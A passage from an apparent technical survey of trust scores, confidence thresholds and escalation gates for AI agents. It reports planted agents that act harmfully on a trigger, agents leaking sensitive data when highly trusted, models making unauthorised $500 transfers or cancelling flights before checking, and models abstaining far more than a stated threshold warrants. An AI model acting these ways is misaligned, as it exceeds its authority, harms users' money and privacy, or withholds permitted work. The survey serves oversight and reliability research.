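| Permission | Cost of an error | Reliability required | Trust threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send routine messages | $10 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Decide ordinary refunds | $50 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
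| Decide $400 refunds | $400 | 0.9875 | 0.96 |

With a separate score for each kind of work, the shop would compare each threshold with the matching score. If the refund agent scores 0.80 on all three kinds of work, it has the first two permissions but not the third. If its accuracy on ordinary refunds falls to 75%, its score for them will drop below 0.75 after about 10 checks, and reviewers will take over those refunds. But two failures in a row also lower the score from 0.80 to 0.74, so the agent will sometimes lose the permission by bad luck. With γ = 0.998, one failure lowers the score by only 0.004, but the shop needs about 77 checks to withdraw the permission after a real decline, or about 770 decisions if it audits a tenth of them.

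The shop can keep a permission from switching on and off by requiring a higher score to restore it than to keep it. *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (Shihab, Felde and colleagues, 2026) simulates such a rule. It combines trust, stability and risk into a score that corresponds to one of six levels of authority. An agent moves up a level only after three consecutive readings at least 0.05 above the boundary. It loses authority immediately, but only if the score falls by more than 0.10 in a single step.

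They compared this rule with one that requires three readings in either direction, using 100 synthetic records with a 20-step decline. The table shows the average number of those steps in which an agent had more authority than its score justified.

| How the score fell | Immediate withdrawal after a sharp drop | Three readings in either direction |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 0.8 | 9.8 |
| Over 5 steps | 18.9 | 10.1 |
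| Over 10 steps | 18.2 | 10.3 |
| Over 20 steps | 15.9 | 9.9 |

When the score declines gradually, the first rule fails because no single drop is large enough to trigger it. Shihab and colleagues suggest also checking whether the score has fallen below the level's boundary, but they didn't test this. Their simulation used no real agent, and the six levels granted no actual permissions.

Some designs let software lower an agent's authority but never raise it. *The Agentic Company OS* (2026) assigns trust to each skill separately, so a sales agent may assess potential customers on its own while its contract negotiation remains restricted. An automatic controller can downgrade a skill after a serious failure, but only a person can upgrade one. *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (2026) also requires a person to approve each increase in autonomy, and recommends continuing spot checks afterwards.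 Those checks also provide data for the agent's record, which would otherwise stop growing just when the agent gained more power.

### Tests of trust scores

The most realistic test, in *DynaTrust* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026), used language models that wrote code together. It included planted agents that behaved normally until a trigger made them act harmfully. Other agents judged suspicious messages, and the system isolated any agent whose Beta score fell below 0.3. The results are averages over four agent frameworks and five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

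| Defence | Harmful actions blocked | Harmless tasks completed | Harmless tasks wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 85.4% | – |
| Isolation after one failed check | 94.8% | 66.5% | 15.3% |
| Trust score | 92.4% | 84.9% | 2.2% |

Judging agents on their whole record avoided nearly all the disruption that zero tolerance caused and blocked almost as many harmful actions. However, it was slow to remove a bad agent. In a 100-step example with 20 planted attacks, it isolated the agent only at step 69. The method also assumes that most of the judging agents are honest.

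After isolating an agent, the system starts a replacement with a clean record. In the example, the replacement had a trust score of about 0.95 within three steps. Trusting it so soon is safe only if the fault lay in the old agent's memory. A replacement that runs the same model on the same instructions may fail in the same way. Jøsang and Ismail noted a similar weakness in online markets, where traders could erase bad ratings by changing their names. Updating a model creates the opposite problem, since the new version may inherit a good record based on the old version's behavior.

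Jlassi and colleagues tested trust scores in a program that decides which of two conflicting claims a shared memory should keep. On a synthetic benchmark, the program with trust scores wrongly replaced a claim in 12.7% of the cases it decided, compared with 15.5% when every score was fixed at 0.5. It also decided 58% of cases instead of 33%. On real social media rumours, it was right in less than a fifth of the cases it decided, with or without trust scores, mainly because it judged the evidence in the posts poorly.

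Nipu and colleagues tested their trust score in a numerical simulation of a single agent. They score five aspects of trust separately, such as accuracy and cooperative behaviour, and combine them into a total that stays close to the lowest score. In 400 runs, the agent's accuracy fell from 90% to 30% while it remained outwardly cooperative, and the system withdrew its permission after an average of 3.1 checks. The total was probably barely above the threshold beforehand, because under their formula three checks lower the accuracy score only from 0.75 to about 0.70. An honest agent that close to the threshold would sometimes lose its permission by chance, but they don't report how often this happened.

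### The cost of misplaced trust

Trust saves work because agents don't have to check everything. In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Chen (2026) measured this in a game where teams of language models had to assemble a password. Checking a teammate's part cost a coin, submitting a wrong password was fatal, and waiting too long eliminated an agent at random. With a partner that was always right, four of six models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6, checked 60% to 85% less than copies of themselves with no memory of earlier games. GPT-5.1 earned 3.80 coins per game. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which kept checking almost as much as before, earned 0.86, and nearly all its losses came from waiting too long. The models also differ in other ways, so trust may not explain the whole gap.

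The objection is that the same savings increase the damage when trust is misplaced. In *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) ran 1,488 synthetic exchanges in which one agent asked for help from another that held sensitive information. With the second agent's trust set at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, Llama-3-8B revealed more than the task required in 5%, 22% and 71% of exchanges respectively. For OpenAI's GPT, the rate rose from 5% at the lowest setting to 41% at the highest. The trust setting also controlled how strictly the agent checked requests and how much detail it gave, so part of the increase was built into the experiment. Xu and colleagues say task success also rose, but the success figures they quote for Llama-3-8B are the same as its exposure figures, so Chen's game is better evidence of the benefit.

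They tested two defences. Dividing the sensitive information among several agents reduced Llama-3-8B's exposure at the highest trust level from 71% to 38%, but raised it at the lowest from 5% to 15%. They attribute the increase to the extra messages. Adding a guardian agent that checks what others are about to reveal reduced exposure at the highest trust level from 71% to 36%. This works only if the guardian doesn't share the other agents' weaknesses.

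Nipu and colleagues reply that the paradox arises from relying on a single score, which an agent can raise just by being agreeable. If every permission also requires a good accuracy score, agreeable behaviour can't make up for bad answers. Their proof requires an informative check for each aspect of trust and knowledge of which aspects depend on which, but many kinds of work lack a reliable check on accuracy.

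A trust score can also mislead when an agent has earned it mostly on easy work. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, which they had built up through honest sales and by rating each other. An agent's record can mislead in the same way even if the agent has no bad intentions. If the refund agent is right on 855 of 900 ordinary refunds but on only 70 of 100 costly ones, its overall record is still 925 out of 1,000.

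Jøsang and Ismail suggest giving valuable transactions more weight. With weights of $50 and $400, the agent's record becomes 0.83, still well above its 0.70 on costly refunds. A separate score for costly refunds would show the problem directly, if the shop has checked enough of them. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) instead limits what reputation can be used for. An agent whose score is above a threshold can get standing permission for routine tasks that are easy to reverse, but permissions in high-stakes fields such as healthcare must also adapt to the risk.

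When models judge trust for themselves, their results differ from those of these formulas. In Chen's game, Claude Sonnet 4.6 directed 57% of its checks at a partner that had failed in the first two games, but only 24% at one that had failed in the first and fifth. A Beta score with forgetting would be lower for the second partner because its last failure was more recent.

### How users' trust changes with experience

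People also extend trust to agents gradually, though usually without calculating a score. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people use its coding agent, Claude Code, which by default asks the user to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on automatic approval of all actions in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that users move from approving every action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary as they gain experience.

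The increase may not be due to trust alone. Some users may have adjusted the default setting or grown tired of approving actions, and those who found the agent unreliable may have left before their 750th session. The study doesn't show how many errors users missed. Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

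Automatically approving every action is also much cruder than setting a threshold for each permission, because it treats reading a file the same as deleting one. Among developers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as tasks grow longer, and that experienced users may account for a disproportionate share of complex tasks. If complex tasks also fail more often, people are less involved in the tasks where errors are more likely.

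## Gating work that takes many steps

The confidence gate applies to one decision at a time, but many tasks require a long series of decisions. To settle a disputed refund, an agent may read the complaint, find the order, check the returns policy, ask the courier for delivery records, work out the amount and pay it. A mistake at any step can spoil the result, so a threshold that is safe for one decision can be much too low for a whole task.

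### How errors add up

If each step succeeds independently with probability p, and mistakes are never corrected, a task of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes about 60% of 50-step tasks. To complete 95% of them, it needs to get each step right about 99.9% of the time (0.95^(1/50)).

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the formula to find the longest task that an agent completes with probability s. This is about ln s / ln p steps, where p is the probability that the agent gets each step right.

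| Reliability per step | Success over 50 steps | Length completed half the time | Length completed 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 7.7% | 13 steps | 1 step |
| 99% | 60.5% | 68 steps | 5 steps |
| 99.9% | 95.1% | 692 steps | 51 steps |
| 99.99% | 99.5% | 6,931 steps | 512 steps |

An improvement from 99% to 99.9% looks tiny in a test of single steps, yet it makes the feasible task ten times longer.

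False rejections add up too. Suppose every step of a 50-step task resembles the shop's 1,000 refund decisions, and reviewers always decide correctly. With a threshold of 0.90, 2% of steps go wrong, so only 36% of tasks succeed, and the agent interrupts a person ten times per task. Raising the threshold to 0.97 increases the success rate to 78%, but also increases interruptions to 25 per task. A long task therefore needs either a much better score than a single decision does, or a gate on only a few of its steps.

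### When errors are not independent

*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) points out that the formula is exact only if errors are independent. Errors violate this assumption in several ways.

If an agent repairs 90% of its mistakes before they do harm, 99% reliability per step effectively becomes 99.9%, and success over 50 steps rises from 60% to 95%. But an agent usually needs outside evidence to repair a mistake, such as a failed test or a courier's record. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, reports that models correcting themselves without such feedback don't reliably improve and sometimes get worse. In one comparison it cites, the most accurate model repaired only 16.7% of its own errors. At that rate, success over 50 steps would rise only to 66%.

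Errors can also make later errors more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Qwen3-32B made almost no mistakes on the first turn, but fewer than half of its runs were still free of errors after 15 turns. The researchers then planted wrong totals in the conversation. The more wrong totals it contained, the more new errors the models made, and this was also true of larger models. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did not have this problem. For the others, deleting the earlier turns helped. *LEAD* (2026) similarly argues that models need to break long tasks into parts to stay reliable.

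Task structure also matters. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) compared three kinds of task and found that success fell fastest in a cipher task, where one early wrong edit invalidates everything after it.

Average success rates can't show whether the risk of failure at each step rises or falls during a task. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that this risk stays constant. If so, tasks completed 80% of the time would be about a third as long as those completed half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by the evaluator METR, had found them to be between a sixth and a quarter as long. Ord later concluded that the risk declines as a task goes on.

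*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99.9% of the time on half of its tasks and 97% of the time on the other half. On average, 58% of tasks survive the first 50 steps, and 81% of those survive the next 50. The risk of failure seems to fall because most of the surviving tasks are easy, but it is constant within every task.

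Zhao also ran four experiments in which two open reasoning models did the same first steps as part of a shorter or a longer task. Doubling the number of steps lowered accuracy on those first steps every time. The largest part of the effect came from the longer lists in the prompt. Developers who predict success on long tasks by multiplying the per-step accuracy measured on short ones may therefore overestimate it. They should calibrate on tasks as long as those the agent will do.

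Confidence scores can hide this accumulation. Mao (2026), in *Thesis Proposal*, describes how a confident mistake can lead to a misleading tool result, which makes the agent more confident at the next step. Mao proposes carrying forward part of the previous step's confidence, and less of it when a tool returns something the agent didn't expect. Suppose the agent's own confidence was 0.90 at the last step and is 0.95 now. With weights of 0.6 on the old score and 0.4 on the new one, the combined score is 0.92 if the tool result was as expected. If a surprising result cuts the old score to 30% of its value, the combined score is 0.54. Mao has not yet tested this on agents that use tools.

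### Acting, checking or escalating

At each step, the agent can act, escalate or gather more evidence first. Suppose it can check a delivery in the courier's system for $0.50. The result supports the agent's proposal 80% of the time when the proposal is right and 20% when it is wrong. If a review costs $5 and an error costs $50, the cost rule gives the following costs per decision.

| Confidence | Act now | Review now | Check, then choose | Cheapest |
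|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | $25.00 | $5.00 | $5.50 | Review |
| 0.80 | $10.00 | $5.00 | $4.10 | Check |
| 0.95 | $2.50 | $5.00 | $2.15 | Check |
| 0.99 | $0.50 | $5.00 | $1.00 | Act |

At a starting confidence of 0.80, a supporting answer raises the confidence to 0.94, so the agent acts, while a contrary one lowers it to 0.50 and the case goes to a reviewer. At 0.99, even a contrary answer leaves the confidence at 0.96, so the agent would act anyway. At 0.50, it would escalate the case whatever the answer. A check is worth paying for only if its result could change the decision. Choosing the cheapest option for each group reduces the total cost for the 1,000 refunds from $2,000 to $1,760.

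The gate now has two thresholds: the agent acts above the upper one, escalates below the lower one and checks in between.

Choosing when to search helps an agent only if the search finds relevant evidence. *Confidence-Gated RAG for Adaptive Retrieval in Sequential Agents* tested a method that used a score to choose at each step whether an agent should search documents, carry out its plan or revise it. The task was to plan a cloud computing setup that met hidden requirements. The method scored best on a rough measure of task completion and searched much less than an agent that searched at every step. But under a strict check of the requirements, the tested agents' success rates ranged from 0% to 7%. The search tools returned at most 2% of the relevant documents in their top ten results.

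### Wald's sequential test

Often one check isn't enough, so the agent has to decide after each result whether to run another. The statistician Abraham Wald solved this problem for industrial inspection in the 1940s. His method keeps a running total of the evidence and stops when it reaches either of two limits.

Suppose the refund agent has to decide whether a claim is valid. It starts at even odds and can run many independent checks like the courier's. It accepts a 6% chance of paying an invalid claim (α) and a 6% chance of refusing a valid one (β).

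1. Calculate the limits. The agent pays when the odds of a valid claim reach (1 − β)/α, or 15.7, and refuses when they fall to β/(1 − α), or 1/15.7.
2. Run a check. A valid claim passes 80% of the time and an invalid one 20%, so a pass multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and a failure divides them by 4.
3. Stop if the odds have reached a limit. Otherwise, run another check.

| Check | Result | Odds of a valid claim | Decision |
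|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pass | 4 | Continue |
| 2 | Fail | 1 | Continue |
| 3 | Pass | 4 | Continue |
| 4 | Pass | 16 | Pay |

In this example, the agent stops as soon as passes outnumber failures by two, or the reverse. It is wrong 5.9% of the time and uses 2.9 checks on average. An agent that always ran five checks and followed the majority would be wrong 5.8% of the time. Waiting for a lead of three reduces errors to 1.5% and takes 4.8 checks on average, while an agent running a fixed number of checks would need 11 to do as well. The sequential test saves so many checks because clear cases end early. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer checks on average.

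The odds multiply like this only if the checks are independent for a given claim, so asking the same model five times about one receipt doesn't count as five checks.

### Why the threshold falls as time runs out

Wald's limits stay the same however long the test takes. Fixed limits are right if every check takes the same effort, the checks are equally informative in every case, and the agent can run as many as it likes. If there is a deadline, the limits should change as it approaches, because stopping then gives up fewer future checks.

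Working backwards from the deadline gives the best rule. Suppose a wrong payment or a wrong refusal costs $50, a check costs $0.50, and no reviewer is available.

| Checks still possible | Confidence at which to stop and decide |
|---|---|
| 3 or more | 0.985 |
| 2 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 0.80 |
| 0 | 0.50 |

With one check left and a confidence of 0.80, the agent should decide at once, at an expected cost of $10, because neither result would change its decision. A pass would confirm the decision, and a failure would leave the odds even. With two checks left, two failures in a row would reverse the decision. Continuing lowers the expected cost to $5.86, so the agent should wait for more evidence. If it could escalate to a reviewer for $5 at the deadline, the final threshold would be the cost rule's 0.90 instead of 0.50.

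A constant cost of waiting lowers the threshold, but the threshold then stays the same over time. With no deadline and checks at $2 each, the agent should always stop at 0.94. If each delay does more harm than the last, for example because the customer is about to give up, the threshold should fall over time, as it does before a deadline.

It should also fall if checks can't settle some cases. When ten checks have produced five passes and five failures, the most likely explanation may be that checks don't work on this claim, perhaps because the courier lost its records. An eleventh check would probably not help, so the agent should escalate. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) lists formal studies that treat escalation by AI agents as a stopping problem of this kind.

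### Cascades from cheap to strong models

In a cascade, a cheap model handles every case first and passes the uncertain ones to a stronger, more expensive model. The three models that Jung and colleagues used in turn formed such a cascade. Most systems pass a case on when the first model's confidence is below a threshold, but what matters, as with human reviewers, is how much better the second model would do. If p₁ and p₂ are the two models' chances of being right, d is the price of the second model and w the cost of an error, passing a case on is worthwhile when

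p₂ − p₁ > d/w.

Suppose the second model is very good at refunds, but unreadable receipts defeat it too and make up most of the group at 0.50.

| First model's confidence | Second model's accuracy | Value of passing a case on |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.52 | $1.00 |
| 0.80 | 0.95 | $7.50 |
| 0.95 | 0.985 | $1.75 |
| 0.99 | 0.995 | $0.25 |

If the second model costs $1.50 per case, the shop should use it only for the two middle groups. A single threshold on the first model's confidence can't select only those groups.

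The first model's confidence is enough on its own when the second model is about equally accurate on all cases, or when the second model's advantage shrinks steadily as that confidence rises. It is unreliable when both models find the same cases hard, when the second model specialises in only some of them, or when mislabelled training cases make the first model's confidence misleading. The developer can then train a small model to predict the difference p₂ − p₁ directly, which requires collecting both models' answers on labelled cases.

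When a stronger model takes over a long task halfway through, it should probably start from checked facts instead of the first model's full transcript, given what Sinha and colleagues found about planted errors.

### Robots that ask for help

Designers can also set a gate to target a success rate over the whole task. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presented an early example, KnowNo, a method for robots that follow spoken or written instructions. If someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave and the counter holds a metal bowl and a plastic one, the robot should ask which one they mean.

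1. A language model proposes four possible next actions, and the system adds a fifth option, "not listed here".
2. The model gives each option a probability.
3. The robot keeps every option whose probability is above a threshold.
4. If exactly one remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks a person to choose.

To set the threshold, the researchers collected 400 example tasks with the right action marked at each step. For each task, they noted the lowest probability the model gave to a right action at any step, and chose a threshold low enough that few tasks fell below it. The guarantee therefore covers the whole task. If they had calibrated each step separately for a 75% success rate, and errors were independent, only 42% of three-step tasks would have been right at every step.

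They tested this with a robot arm that sorted toy food according to a simulated person's partly hidden preferences. With a target of 75%, the robot completed 74% of 50 tasks, compared with 38% when it never asked for help. But it asked at 58% of steps and in 92% of tasks. A simpler method, which collected options until their probabilities added up to a set total, completed 72% of tasks and asked in all of them. Calibration brought success close to the target, but the robot still relied heavily on help because its language model, Google's PaLM 2, was often unsure. The guarantee holds only if the person answers correctly and the robot carries out each action properly. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, the 2024 method that weights whichever outcomes it observes, later let robots adjust their uncertainty estimates while in use.

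### Acting when a lower bound clears the threshold

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds*, apply a similar idea to models that debate a question. Their method, presented at the machine learning conference ICML 2026, decides after each round whether to answer, continue or send the question to a person. It summarises the debate by two numbers: the average probability the models give the leading answer, and its lead over the runner-up. It then finds the most similar debates in a set with known answers and calculates a cautious estimate of the chance that the leading answer is right:

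L = (share right among the k most similar debates) − (allowance for their differences) − √(ln(T m/δ) / 2k).

Here T is the maximum number of rounds, m is the number of values of k that the method tries, and δ is the accepted chance that the estimate is too high. The system answers as soon as L reaches the threshold. In an example from the paper, L starts at 0.72 and passes a threshold of 0.90 in the third round.

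The user sets a budget, the largest share of questions the system may answer wrongly. The method subtracts 5 percentage points for statistical error and information lost in the summary, and the rest determines the threshold. A budget of 15%, for instance, gives a threshold of 0.90. In the experiments, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B debated multiple-choice questions for up to four rounds.

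| Benchmark | Budget | Error rate if the system always answers after round 4 | Questions answered | Accuracy on those | Wrong answers as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 22% | 5% | 75.5% | 97.1% | 2.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 33% | 8% | 84.4% | 96.4% | 3.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 38% | 16% | 71.1% | 93.9% | 4.4% |
| LogiQA | 31% | 24% | 27.9% | 88.9% | 3.2% |

Wang and colleagues emphasise that the method used only 9% to 12% of its budget on these four benchmarks. This is less impressive than it sounds, because they chose each budget so that the method would use at most 10% of it on part of the training data. Every budget was also larger than the error rate of a system that always answers after the last round, so that system would have stayed within budget without any gate.

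The formula helps explain why the budgets were so loose. With their settings and 512 similar debates, the last term is 0.076, so L can't exceed 0.92 even if the leading answer was right in all 512. Still, on BIG-Bench Hard the method also worked with a budget of 15%, answering 75% of questions with 99% accuracy. Two smaller, harder benchmarks, GPQA and MuSR, had too little data for a useful guarantee at any moderate budget.

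When the researchers tuned a simple confidence threshold to answer the same share of questions as their method, its accuracy was within half a percentage point of the method's on all four benchmarks. They say they aimed to derive the threshold from a budget before deployment, not to beat tuned thresholds. The clearest practical gain came from stopping early. On BIG-Bench Hard, the method stopped after 1.8 rounds on average and answered as many questions, with the same accuracy, as a version that always waited for the fourth round.

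### Agents that may quit

Both methods need labelled examples. Telling an agent that it may stop does not. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 12 models in 144 simulated scenarios involving tools such as bank accounts, medical records and door locks. The users' requests were harmless but left out something important. Each model worked with three prompts: one that didn't mention quitting, one that allowed it, and one that required it if, for example, the agent could not rule out harm from any available action. Another model rated safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3.

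Allowing agents to quit raised safety by 0.17 on average. Telling them when to quit raised it by 0.40, while helpfulness fell by only 0.03. In one scenario, a user asked an agent to send an entire Bitcoin balance to an address saved in a note, but the note contained two addresses. An agent that was only allowed to quit noticed the problem and sent the money to the first address anyway, while an agent that was told when to quit stopped and asked.

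| Model | Safety, no mention of quitting | Safety, told when to quit | Helpfulness before and after | Tasks quit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.01 | 2.22 | 1.05, 1.03 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 | 1.87 | 1.16, 0.85 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 | 2.11 | 1.96, 1.91 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.78, 0.81 | 0% |

The loss of helpfulness was small, but it may be larger in ordinary work. The researchers used scenarios designed to make agents fail, so quitting was often the right choice, and an agent that quit every task would have looked very safe. Measuring false rejections also requires tasks that the agent should finish.

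### Where the gate must sit

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) provides those tasks in a benchmark of 263 pairs, set in 42 simulated environments. The agent should carry out one task in each pair and decline the other or ask for clarification. The two tasks differ in a single detail, such as a missing tool or a record that contradicts a file. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that chooses at random scores at most 25%.

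| Model | Right on tasks to do | Right on tasks to decline | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| Average of 17 models | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

The figures in the last column are close to the product of the two before it, as expected if being good at a task were unrelated to knowing when to decline it. Within each model, Liu and colleagues found almost no correlation between the two abilities, and the slight correlation they did find tended to be negative. Agents were best at declining when they lacked a necessary tool and worst when sources contradicted each other. They were no more careful with tasks that changed something, such as sending money, than with tasks that only asked for a report.

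The test included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which newer models have since replaced. The newer models may do better, but progress across generations has been mixed. Claude and Gemini models became better at declining, while GPT-5 and DeepSeek models became better at acting but worse at declining. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which follows 15 agents on two benchmarks, also finds that recent gains in capability have brought only small gains in reliability.

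In the most instructive failures, the agent declined too late. Seven models that were asked to cancel a flight and rebook under contradictory conditions cancelled it before noticing the contradiction. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 made unauthorised transfers of $500 after acknowledging that the tool for verifying them was missing. Such failures occurred in 2.6% of all runs on tasks the agent should have declined, but in about one in ten of GPT-5.1's runs on the tasks in this group that involved changing something.

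A gate on the agent's final answer would come too late in these cases, because the agent has already half done the task that its answer correctly declines. The gate has to come just before the first irreversible step, and it should also check whether the agent can complete the rest of the task. For the flight, that means confirming that a suitable seat is free before cancelling, or booking the new flight first. A permission check on one command at a time could easily miss this, since cancelling a flight is a routine customer request.

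The gate also shouldn't rely only on the agent's own judgement. When agents had to discover the problem during the task, in 74% of the cases where they failed to decline, a tool had already shown them the problem. A separate program could block any transfer that lacks a completed verification, whatever the agent concludes.

The confidence score checked before a payment has to cover every step the payment depends on. Suppose an agent prepares a $400 refund in five steps, each with a confidence of 0.99. Each step would pass the 0.9875 threshold for such refunds. But if errors are independent, all five steps are right only 95% of the time, and paying has an expected loss of $19.60, compared with $5 for a review. A gate that multiplies the five scores just before the payment would send the case to a reviewer. The earlier steps don't need gates because they only read information and the agent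 can repeat them. With a single gate, the reviewer looks at the case only once.

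## Whether language models follow a threshold they are given

The gates described so far compare a score with a threshold in ordinary software outside the model. A developer can instead put the threshold in the prompt and let the model decide, for example by telling the refund agent to act only if it is more than 90% sure. This needs no extra calls and no access to token probabilities. It works only if the model can estimate well how likely it is to be right and compares that estimate with the number in the prompt. In experiments so far, models often abstain more when the prompt gives them the option, but they follow the number loosely or not at all.

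### Stating the threshold in the question

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) proposes telling models how a test scores mistakes. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing never lowers a model's score. An earlier version, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), found this kind of grading in nine of ten popular benchmarks. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost every question and is wrong more than three-quarters of the time. It still gets slightly more questions right than GPT-5-mini, which makes far fewer errors because it often abstains.

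Under the proposed rule, the question states a threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). If an answer is right with probability p, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive only when p exceeds t. A threshold of 0.75 corresponds to a penalty of 3 points, and a threshold of 0.9 to a penalty of 9.

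| Chance of being right | Expected score with no penalty | With t = 0.75 | With t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | −1.00 | −4.00 |

The shop's costs imply the same penalty as t = 0.9. Compared with a $5 review, a right automatic decision saves $5 and a wrong one costs an extra $45, nine times as much. Developers who copy the 2025 wording should correct its penalty for t = 0.75, which it gives as 2 instead of 3. With a penalty of 2, a model gains on average by answering whenever its probability of being right is above 0.67.

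An equivalent version of the rule gives t points for abstaining and nothing for a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues used this version in their test because they consider it easier to understand. If abstaining earns 75% of the credit, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

The main argument for stating the threshold t in the question is that models can't be compared fairly when the penalty for errors is hidden. A bold model does best when the penalty is small and a cautious one when it is large, so the ranking depends on a number that neither model could take into account. If t is stated, one model can in principle be the best at every threshold. The stated threshold has to be clear, but it need not match the real harm of an error, which varies with the user and the task.

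The test covered four frontier models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) on 4,326 SimpleQA questions. According to Moon, all four abstained more as the threshold t rose, but not enough at 0.75 and 0.9, where each would have scored higher by declining every question. This happens when a model's accuracy on the questions it answers is below t.

### Confidence as a cause of abstention

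Kumaran and colleagues examined what drives the decision to abstain in GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. They used 1,000 SimpleQA questions rewritten as multiple choice, in four phases:

1. The model chose among four answers and could not abstain. The researchers recorded its confidence, both from token probabilities and as a verbal rating.
2. The same questions came back with abstention as a fifth option.
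3. The researchers raised or lowered confidence inside one model and counted how often it abstained.
4. The prompt told the model to abstain when its confidence was below a stated threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100%.

In the first phase, GPT-4o answered 63.7% of the questions correctly. In the second, it abstained on 56.6% of them and answered 69.1% of the rest correctly. Its confidence in the first phase was the best predictor of which questions it would skip, with an effect about ten times as large as that of the question's difficulty or topic. Its implicit threshold, the confidence at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain, was about 77%. The shift from abstaining to answering was gradual, and the fitted curve implies that the model would still abstain about a quarter of the time at a confidence of 97%. The threshold also depends on the prompt, which advised the model to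 be cautious and warned that some questions might have no correct option, although all of them had one.

GPT-4o was not very good at choosing which questions to skip. Skipping at random would have left its accuracy at 63.7%, so its choices added only about 5 percentage points. The confidence score that the researchers computed from its token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.90. Answering the same number of questions, but choosing those with the highest scores, would probably have raised accuracy far more.

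The third phase tested whether confidence causes abstention or merely accompanies it. The researchers took 25 questions on which Gemma 3 27B strongly preferred an answer to abstaining and 25 on which it barely did, all answered correctly. They averaged the model's activations for each group and subtracted the second average from the first. Adding this difference to the activations on 500 other questions should raise the model's confidence, and subtracting it should lower it. Gemma abstained on 28.2% of questions without intervention, 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence.

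This is good evidence that a signal inside the model controls abstention, but weaker evidence that the signal is purely confidence in the answer. The researchers built it from the model's preference for answering over abstaining, so it may also contain a general inclination to pick or avoid the fifth option. They attribute 67% of the effect to confidence moving from the abstention option to the answers, but confidence in the abstention option is the probability of choosing it, so that percentage partly restates the result. The experiment also involved only one model. The signal is also a poor indicator of whether an answer is correct. As Gemma went from answering a third of the questions to answering 93%, its accuracy on the questions it answered fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%.

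In the fourth phase, all four models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but they deviated from it in different ways. GPT-4o abstained too often. When its confidence was 80%, it should have answered at any threshold below 80%, but at a threshold of 46% it was as likely to abstain as to answer. At a threshold of 10%, it abstained on 47% of the questions. It should have answered all of them, because even a random guess among four options is right 25% of the time.

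If a model follows the rule, one extra point of confidence should offset one extra point of threshold, giving a fitted value of 1. The fitted values were 1.80 for GPT-4o, 1.49 for Qwen, 1.05 for DeepSeek and 0.66 for Gemma. DeepSeek came close to 1, but this measure does not detect a constant bias towards answering or abstaining.

When the researchers took GPT-4o's token probabilities in this phase from the prompt that contained the threshold, the scores already reflected the decision to answer or abstain. A developer who combines a stated threshold with a confidence score should therefore measure confidence with a prompt that doesn't mention the threshold.

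### Implicit thresholds for escalating

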